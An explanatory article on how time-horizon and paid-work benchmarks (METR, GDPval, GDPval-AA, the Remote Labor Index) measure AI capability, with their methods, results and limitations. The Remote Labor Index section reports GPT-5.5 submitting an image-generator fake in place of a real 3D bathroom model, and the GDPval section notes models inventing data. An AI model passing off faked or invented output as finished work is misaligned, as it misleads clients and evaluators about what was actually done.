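# Paid-work benchmarks and time horizons as measures of what AI systems can do

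## What a time horizon measures and why other measures were sought

Time horizons and paid-work benchmarks are two ways of measuring how much work an AI system can do without help. A time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A paid-work benchmark uses tasks taken from or modelled on work that people do for pay, and measures how often the result is good enough. Forecasters, policymakers and AI companies treat both kinds of score as evidence about what AI systems could do outside the test. People who fear that an AI system might pursue harmful aims, its own or its user's, need more from the scores than others do, because they want to know whether it could carry out a long plan in the world while other people tried to stop it.

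Such a plan is difficult partly because the world is untidy. Dealing with that takes open-world competence, the ability to reach goals where nobody has fully specified the task or prepared the setting, where the agent has to look for information, and where conditions change along the way. An agent told to set up a company abroad, for example, must find out which forms apply and notice that a fee has gone up. Opposition is a separate difficulty, in which other people or AI systems act to make the agent fail or to gain at its expense. Opponents can respond to what the agent does. A bank investigator who spots one false invoice starts checking the rest, whereas a confusing form gets no harder once the agent has worked it out. An agent that can handle the form may not be able to handle the investigator, so a test of one skill is at best indirect evidence about the other.

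### How METR computes a horizon

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people from one second to thirty hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, writing a script that converts data between two formats takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies thirtyfold takes eight hours. Software scores every attempt. When a task's score is not simply pass or fail, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts any lower score as a failure.

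METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and collected over 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

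Then the model attempts each task about eight times, working inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The result is a table of successes and failures, each with a human time beside it. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to that table, with the logarithm of human time as the predictor:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure adjusts h and β so that the curve matches the recorded results as closely as possible, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the predicted chance is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so that each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β.

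For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which cites METR's evaluation. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.8. A 16-hour task is seven times as long as the 50% horizon, and 7^β is about 4.9, so the predicted chance of success on that task is 1/(1 + 4.9), or 17%.

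That 17% is a prediction that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers whether an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each further minute of human-equivalent work. If so, GPT-5's chance of success would halve with every additional 137 minutes, and would be under 1% on a 16-hour task. The two curves agree at the 50% mark but differ about twentyfold at 16 hours. The half-life curve also implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, so it fits GPT-5 less well at the short end. Anyone who wants to bound the chance that a model completes a long task is relying on the tail of the curve, where the data are thinnest.

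The 80% figure is also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log time. They found that task difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises roughly in step with log time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon falls within the flat part of the curve, where a slight change in success rate moves the horizon a long way, so the value of 0.8 for β is best treated as approximate.

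### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, and human time serves as a measure of how hard a task is. People often misread the figure as the length of time the model can work alone. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A large volume of work also doesn't make a task long. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out, whereas debugging a complex system is harder to divide because each repair exposes the next fault.

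The 50% success rate is also easy to misread as an even chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a plan with several steps, an agent that can retry gains a good deal on steps where its results are mixed and nothing on steps it always fails, and the horizon alone is not enough to predict which kind a given step will be.

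A time horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. METR timed professionals who were new to each task and had the same instructions as the model, so a two-hour horizon is best compared with two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

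### The trend, and the end of the ruler

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Across all the models they tested, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter and doubled at almost the same rate. On the larger, 228-task suite that METR adopted in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months.

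This rate of growth is more reliable than any single model's score. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. In a note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors also described individual horizons as uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

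During 2026 the models became too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated". In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, adds that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

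The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. METR had been saving on timings for some time. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the 228-task suite have lengths estimated by an expert because timings were missing or unusable, and Cotra notes that these are more often the long tasks.

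Cotra also doubts that the concept of a time horizon will stay meaningful as tasks get much longer. Five people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well and can nearly always divide one that takes several years. If long projects are made up of shorter ones, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Even so, a model with a one-week horizon isn't necessarily limited to week-long projects.

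On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results on a new set of tasks. Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks extend the measure to longer horizons, but the results are less certain than before because most of the human times behind them are estimates.

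The update also includes a few tasks that call for judgment and have no answer a program could check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

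### Why a longer ruler is not enough

More long tasks would fix the saturation, but the suite would still cover a narrow range of work. It has been narrow from the start because METR wanted tasks that are fair to both people and models and that a program can score. The tasks are therefore self-contained and well specified, and nearly all concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR warns that horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude, that models do worse on messier tasks, and that scores drop when people judge the whole result. The tasks also involve almost no other agents. According to the note on limitations, none involves a back-and-forth with a human. Only five tasks in the original suite involve anything like an opponent, in that they ask for code robust to an adversary.

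Companies have begun to publish figures that help gauge how much this narrowness might matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers give to its coding agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. For comparison, a model with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's value of β should succeed on about 89% of three-hour tasks. In a further breakdown of the results, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

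The choice of human, and not only the untidiness of real work, could account for much of the gap. Suppose OpenAI's three hours are for an insider who knows the code. At METR's ratio of 5 to 18, an outside contractor would need 15 to 54 hours. The same curve then predicts between 69% and 44% success, a range that includes OpenAI's figure at its lower end. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a larger gap. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 18 would likewise explain much of that difference, but not all of it. Naam also converts to METR's scale through a composite index of benchmark scores, which adds further error.

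A cleaner approach is to give models real work and check whether the result is good enough. The research group Epoch AI gave tasks from its own office to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest on its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

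Two larger tests had taken that approach since the autumn of 2025. GDPval, from OpenAI, tests models on producing the kinds of documents, spreadsheets and slides that professionals in 44 occupations make in their jobs. Experts from the same occupation compare each deliverable with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's version at least as good.

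The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Its main score is the automation rate, the share of projects where human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

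## How GDPval scores occupational work

GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product, and OpenAI chose its occupations by their weight in the American economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they took the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wage bill, roughly the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. A common job can qualify even if it pays badly, so the list includes order clerks, concierges and recreation workers as well as lawyers and financial managers. Eight sectors have five occupations each and retail has four, for a total of 44.

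To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the researchers used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every listed task as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance. They kept occupations where digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work. Registered nurses and police supervisors meet that threshold, but GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer, such as a nurse writing a care plan.

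Economic weight affects only which occupations GDPval includes. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so order clerks count as much toward the final score as software developers.

Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the writer's own deliverable, meaning the finished file or files requested. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), some deliverables are real past work and others are "similarly constructed".

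AI models screened each submitted task for faults, such as a missing file or work that seemed to need only five minutes. Human reviewers then checked it at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the materials supplied. This check makes the comparison between model and human fair, but it also excludes any task where the worker would first have to find information that wasn't supplied.

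The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, and the paper's results come from these. The task writers estimated that the median public task takes five hours and the longest takes 100, and other reviewers checked these estimates. METR instead timed people working on most of its tasks. The public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, but only 208 (about 14%) of the 1,470 specific job tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count there.

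### One task: a stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one of the public tasks in full on its web page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The model acts as a touring band's audio technician, who has to send each venue a drawing of how the band sets up on stage.

The band has two lead singers, a drummer who also sings, a guitarist and a bassist. The lead singers hear themselves through earpieces, so each of their microphones needs a splitter that sends one signal to the singer and another to the venue's mixing desk. They also want to hear their voices through wedges, the floor loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer has no earpiece and wants a wedge at about the ten o'clock position that plays both singers' voices. The bassist also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, and each needs its own DI box, an adapter that connects an instrument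 to the desk.

The deliverable is a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. It must include icons for all the equipment and, at the top, numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The numbers on the monitor wedges must run counterclockwise from stage right. Stage right is the performers' right, which is the left side of this page, so the correct order is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums. A model that places stage right on the right of the page will draw the band in mirror image.

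A program could check the numbering, but it would struggle to judge whether a stagehand at an unfamiliar venue could read the drawing at a glance. GDPval relies on human judges for this kind of quality. The task is also much tidier than the job it comes from, because the request already contains everything the band wants, down to the drummer's monitor wedge, and nobody changes their mind.

### From comparisons to a percentage

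Each grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the task writer, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the 2025 results, every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. At an hour each, the comparisons for one model would take an expert about a year of full-time work, though graders who ranked several models' files together would have needed less time.

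If graders preferred the model's stage plot in three of the nine comparisons, called one a tie and preferred the technician's in five, the win-or-tie rate for that task would be 4/9, or 44%.

Because a tie counts as much as a win, a rate of 50% does not quite mean that the model and the human did equally well. If graders called a fifth of all comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%, and so would the human by the same calculation. Subtracting the rate from 100% gives a safer measure, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the human's work. For a rate of 47.6%, that share is 52.4%.

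Each comparison sets the AI's work against that of one professional, who also wrote the request. That professional has an advantage wherever the request leaves something unsaid. Another professional with 14 years' experience might have done better or worse, and the win-or-tie rate can't show by how much.

Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the contents, and they note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers also ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to get its file-creation features, while they gave OpenAI's models web search, a code interpreter and extra software libraries, so the results reflect these different setups as well as the models. Graders agreed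 with one another only 71% of the time, which makes small differences in scores less reliable.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described GPT-5 as a close second. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues list win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. They define a win there as a deliverable rated better than the human's, so these rates may leave out ties and understate how close GPT-5 came to Claude. The win rate for OpenAI's models roughly tripled between GPT-4o, from spring 2024, and GPT-5, from summer 2025.

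The researchers also sorted the graders' written reasons to see why models lost. Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text.

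Some of GPT-5's losses were easy to prevent. More than half of the PDFs it generated contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images, look at them and fix what was wrong. They also had it produce four versions of each deliverable and used a GPT-5 judge to pick the best. The share of runs in which the model inspected its own output rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%. The prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

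The five-point gain is a real improvement for anyone who has to send the file to a client, but GPT-5 had no added knowledge of law or nursing. The win-or-tie rate can rise because a model's professional judgment improves or because it checks the page before submitting it. The difference matters when estimating whether a model could carry out a long plan, because checking its own work would help with almost any plan, while tidy slides would help with very few.

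### The rates in 2026

OpenAI continued to use GDPval in its model announcements, and in December 2025 it claimed more for GPT-5.2 than the test supports. According to Forward Future's *Genie's not going back in the bottle*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman later wished the company had said that the model outperforms professionals at "small tasks in 44 occupations". The range of occupations is still impressive, though a five-hour task is small compared with a whole job.

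OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders preferred the human's version in about 15% of comparisons with the best model, down from 52% in the first results seven months earlier.

Small gaps between these models' scores mean little. If OpenAI still used nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 84.9% would be between 1.6 and 4.7 points, depending on how often the nine comparisons on a task came out the same. The 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be noise. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version meant to be more accurate, scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5.

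The April figures appear to be the last win-or-tie rates that OpenAI published for a new flagship model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, the results table in its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave scores on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test. The top GPT-5.6 model scored 1,748 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. These scores use a different kind of scale and do not convert into the old percentages.

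### GDPval-AA: models ranked against models

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks but compares models' submissions with each other instead of with a human's deliverable, and uses an AI judge instead of a human grader. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. Each model attempts every task once, in the same scaffold, with tools for running code, searching the web and viewing images. It has up to 250 turns and may abandon a task as impossible. The judge then sees two models' submissions for the same task, labelled only A and B, and picks the one that better answers the request. The judge for each comparison comes from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

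Artificial Analysis turns these decisions into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead corresponds to 10-to-1 odds of winning a pairwise comparison. Artificial Analysis anchors the scale by assigning 1600 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum reasoning setting, and fits every other rating relative to it.

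In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the table with 1866, give or take 26. It was 266 points ahead of the DeepSeek model, which gives odds of 10^(266/400), or about 4.6 to 1, and an expected share of 82%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1856. A nine-point lead gives an expected share of just over 51%, and the intervals overlap almost completely, so these three models are effectively level. None of the top 15 entries was an OpenAI model.

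The 82% is a prediction from the fitted ratings, and the share of actual verdicts in Opus 5.5's favour could well be lower. The current version of the test uses a statistical model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong submission. In the usual form of that model, a judge who is right 90% of the time would choose Opus 5.5 in about 76% of comparisons. The judges may also have seen few direct comparisons between these two models. After an initial round, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative, and estimates the gap between a strong model and a weak one from comparisons involving the models rated between them.

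### Why the rating cannot show parity with people

The anchor of 1600 is an arbitrary value assigned to a Chinese AI model, and adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. The ratings would also be the same whether human professionals beat every model on the list or lost to all of them, so Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 doesn't show whether it is as good as a professional.

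An earlier version had a human reference point. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 2 in June, it set human performance at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818. Taken literally, an 818-point lead means that judges would prefer the model's work about 110 times for every time they preferred the human's. That ratio is far higher than any that human graders had reported for other models in April.

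The two scales match poorly, as results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points on version 2 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962. Against a human professional rated 1,000, those ratings imply expected shares of 94% and 45%. OpenAI's earlier win-or-tie rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 84.9% and 67.3%. The treatment of ties can't explain the mismatch, because counting ties in full can only raise a model's share, and GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate is lower than the share its rating implies. The judges and scaffolds also differed, and it isn't possible to tell from the published numbers which mattered more.

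Version 2.1 replaced the human anchor with the DeepSeek model and changed how the ratings are fitted, so 1000 may no longer mark human performance. The same model can also receive different ratings on different versions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a rating of 1932 for that model on the original scale, a week before version 2 rated it 1818. The original test used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and its early leader was GPT-5.2 with 1428, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The difference between that 1428 and the 1866 of November 2026 therefore does not measure a year's progress.

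Artificial Analysis could restore the human comparison by entering the professionals' own files alongside the models' and publishing the rating those files receive. That would show how AI judges rate human work, which may differ from how a professional in the field would rate it.

### Public tasks and the supposed lack of a ceiling

Anyone can download the requests and reference files for the 220 public tasks. A developer could train a model on them directly, or commission thousands of similar tasks and train on those. Training on similar tasks is harder to object to, since a model that gets better at stage plots, care plans and sales forecasts in general is more useful. But it still makes the score weaker evidence about other kinds of work, and people would like to use GDPval to estimate how well a model does work it was not prepared for.

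OpenAI reports that an experimental version of GPT-5 did better on GDPval after additional training. Experts could check whether models have learned the public tasks by grading their work on both those and the 1,100 tasks OpenAI has not published. If a model did much better on the public tasks, that would suggest it had learned them. A small gap would suggest it had not learned those particular tasks, though it wouldn't rule out heavy training on tasks of the same general type.

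Artificial Analysis has moved its overall index away from public tests. GDPval-AA had the largest weight of any test in the June 2026 version, at 20%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight "to prevent gaming" and added one of its own, AA-Briefcase, which covers office projects that last several weeks. Version 5.0 of the index dropped GDPval-AA, which is now a standalone test.

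Patwardhan and colleagues list having no upper limit among GDPval's advantages over tests that models soon max out. They reason that because the main score comes from comparisons, researchers can replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models. With the human baseline in place, however, the win-or-tie rate cannot exceed 100%, and GPT-5.5 had already reached 84.9%. The practical ceiling is probably lower, because graders often disagree and will sometimes prefer the human's file even when most other graders would not.

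GDPval-AA replaces the baseline with a model, so its Elo ratings can rise indefinitely even though the tasks stay the same. Once two models can both draw a stage plot with every monitor wedge in the right place, a judge has to choose between them on layout or polish, and the winner's rating rises just as it would if it had done something the other could not. Ratings can keep rising long after the tasks have stopped being difficult, and by then a higher rating is very weak evidence that a model could handle harder work.

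## How the Remote Labor Index scores freelance projects

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are mostly longer than GDPval's tasks and look less like office work. The client typically wants a 3D model, an animation, a piece of music or a set of building plans, and the AI system must produce all the files by itself.

### Where the projects come from

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that didn't suit a standard test, along with several kinds of writing that AI systems could already do. For each remaining category, they posted a job advert offering to buy samples of past work. The 358 freelancers they recruited had, on average, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364 on Upwork. These freelancers submitted 550 projects and received an average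 of $41 for each.

After several rounds of checks, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. Mazeika and colleagues attribute 207 to the adverts and 7 to further hiring and special commissions. They found 33 more online and asked the creators for permission to use them. These counts add up to 247, so a final check probably removed seven projects. The specially commissioned projects may never have had an ordinary client.

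Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's own deliverable. The researchers replaced company names and logos, blurred clients' faces and put every brief into the same format. They also made sure the brief and files contain everything needed for the job, so an RLI project is as self-contained as a GDPval task.

Evaluators must be able to see or hear the finished work in a web viewer. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that this requirement skews the index towards multimedia. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture are prominent, while most of GDPval consists of research and writing. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

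The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large jobs, of up to 450 hours and $22,500, raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633. Mazeika and colleagues also checked 275 completed jobs from a random sample of Upwork freelancers and found a similar average length. Freelancers reported their own hours, and did so for only 84% of projects, so these figures are less reliable than METR's timings. The hours matter little to the main score, which counts every project equally, and success on the index does not fall as the hours rise.

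### One project: redesigning an apartment

One of the ten public projects is an interior design job that took a freelancer 22 hours, according to Brand and Burnham. The client supplies a scanned property plan, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. The brief calls for three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for the whole apartment. Each bathroom design needs a sheet of materials, the 3D model and at least three realistic images, including one from above.

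The designer then has to pick one furniture layout and draw detailed plans for it, showing the lights, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The supplied plan is metric, but the furniture dimensions must be in feet and inches. The client also wants a clean computer tracing of the original plan with the walls, doors and windows correctly aligned.

In the 2025 tests, the AI system received the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. Evaluators opened its work in the web viewer next to the freelancer's. They read the brief, studied the human version and then examined the AI's files, for up to 20 minutes. They could stop early if they found a fatal flaw, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Each wrote down a reason for their verdict, and the majority of three evaluators decided the result.

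The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows how three newer models handled this project. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had faked with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a misshapen set of untextured blocks. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the problem until someone opened the model to change the tiles.

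Of the three AI models, Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate floor plan and built the most detailed 3D model, but a client still would not accept its work as finished.

### What counts as a pass

Evaluators give each AI deliverable one of three ratings:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's version, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would refuse it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
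3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's version.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. An AI system that produces 90% of the files for the apartment project gets the same credit as one that produces an empty folder.

The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep evaluators from judging by personal taste. They are trained to imagine that they commissioned the job, and to allow the AI the same minor flaws the original client tolerated in the human version. If the freelancer left out something unimportant, the AI can leave it out too. In fewer than 20 projects, the freelancer added features that the final brief doesn't request, and evaluators get a note with instructions to ignore them.

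Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, written lists of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below a professional standard, especially in design. For example, the client in a jewellery project from the July update wants a copy of an engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, a pointed oval. The deliverables are a 3D model and realistic images in rose gold and yellow gold.

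Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the ring unprofessional. The ring could easily have passed a rubric that listed the stone, the two metals and the required files. Someone could add a line about prongs, but only after noticing that they were a problem.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. Almost every project failed in 2025, so they would have agreed often even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables with each other, a harder question with three possible answers, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

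The researchers' own audits are more informative. To catch undeserved successes, the researchers re-examined every project that evaluators had passed. Two of them also rechecked a random sample of 50 comparisons for undeserved failures and found none. With a sample that small, the true share of wrongly rejected deliverables could have been as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time. The low scores of 2025 were probably about right, but the audit can't rule out an automation rate of 7 or 8%.

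Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as AI work improved, because glaring errors would become rarer and evaluations would take longer. The 94.4% agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the 2026 scores are.

### From six projects to thirty-eight

In October 2025, Manus, a commercial AI agent, had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus passed only six projects, GPT-5 four and Gemini two.

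Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, lists the later results on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own agent software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | Improved in-house scaffold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
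| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex CLI with a critic agent, $50 per project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic agent, $50 per project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with a critic agent, $150 per project |

The leaderboard seems to count all 240 projects, including the ten public ones, although Scale Labs says it counts only the 230 private ones. Its percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240 but mostly don't match whole numbers out of 230. This makes little difference to the main result, because even if Fable 5 had learned all ten public projects in training, it would have passed at least 28 others.

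Several early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* and Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later and restored it on 1 July.

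Fable 5's rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 passes, and its rate of 15.8% on all 240 means 38. If the earlier verdicts stood, it passed three of the remaining 22, or about 14%. That is close to its earlier rate, as one would expect if the missing projects were typical. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says these projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The 15.8% figure is the better one to use because it covers all 240 projects.

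The 15.8% score also appears to be the latest top score. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page that takes its results from the two developers' leaderboards, showed nothing newer in November 2026 and still described scores as in the low single digits. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra seem to have no published results. Models have improved quickly since July, so the best current system may do considerably better.

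### Near misses and empty files

Many of the failures in 2025 were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations. About 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% had files that were inconsistent with one another. Some deliverables had more than one fault. One system delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In some sets of architectural images, the house looked different from one view to the next.

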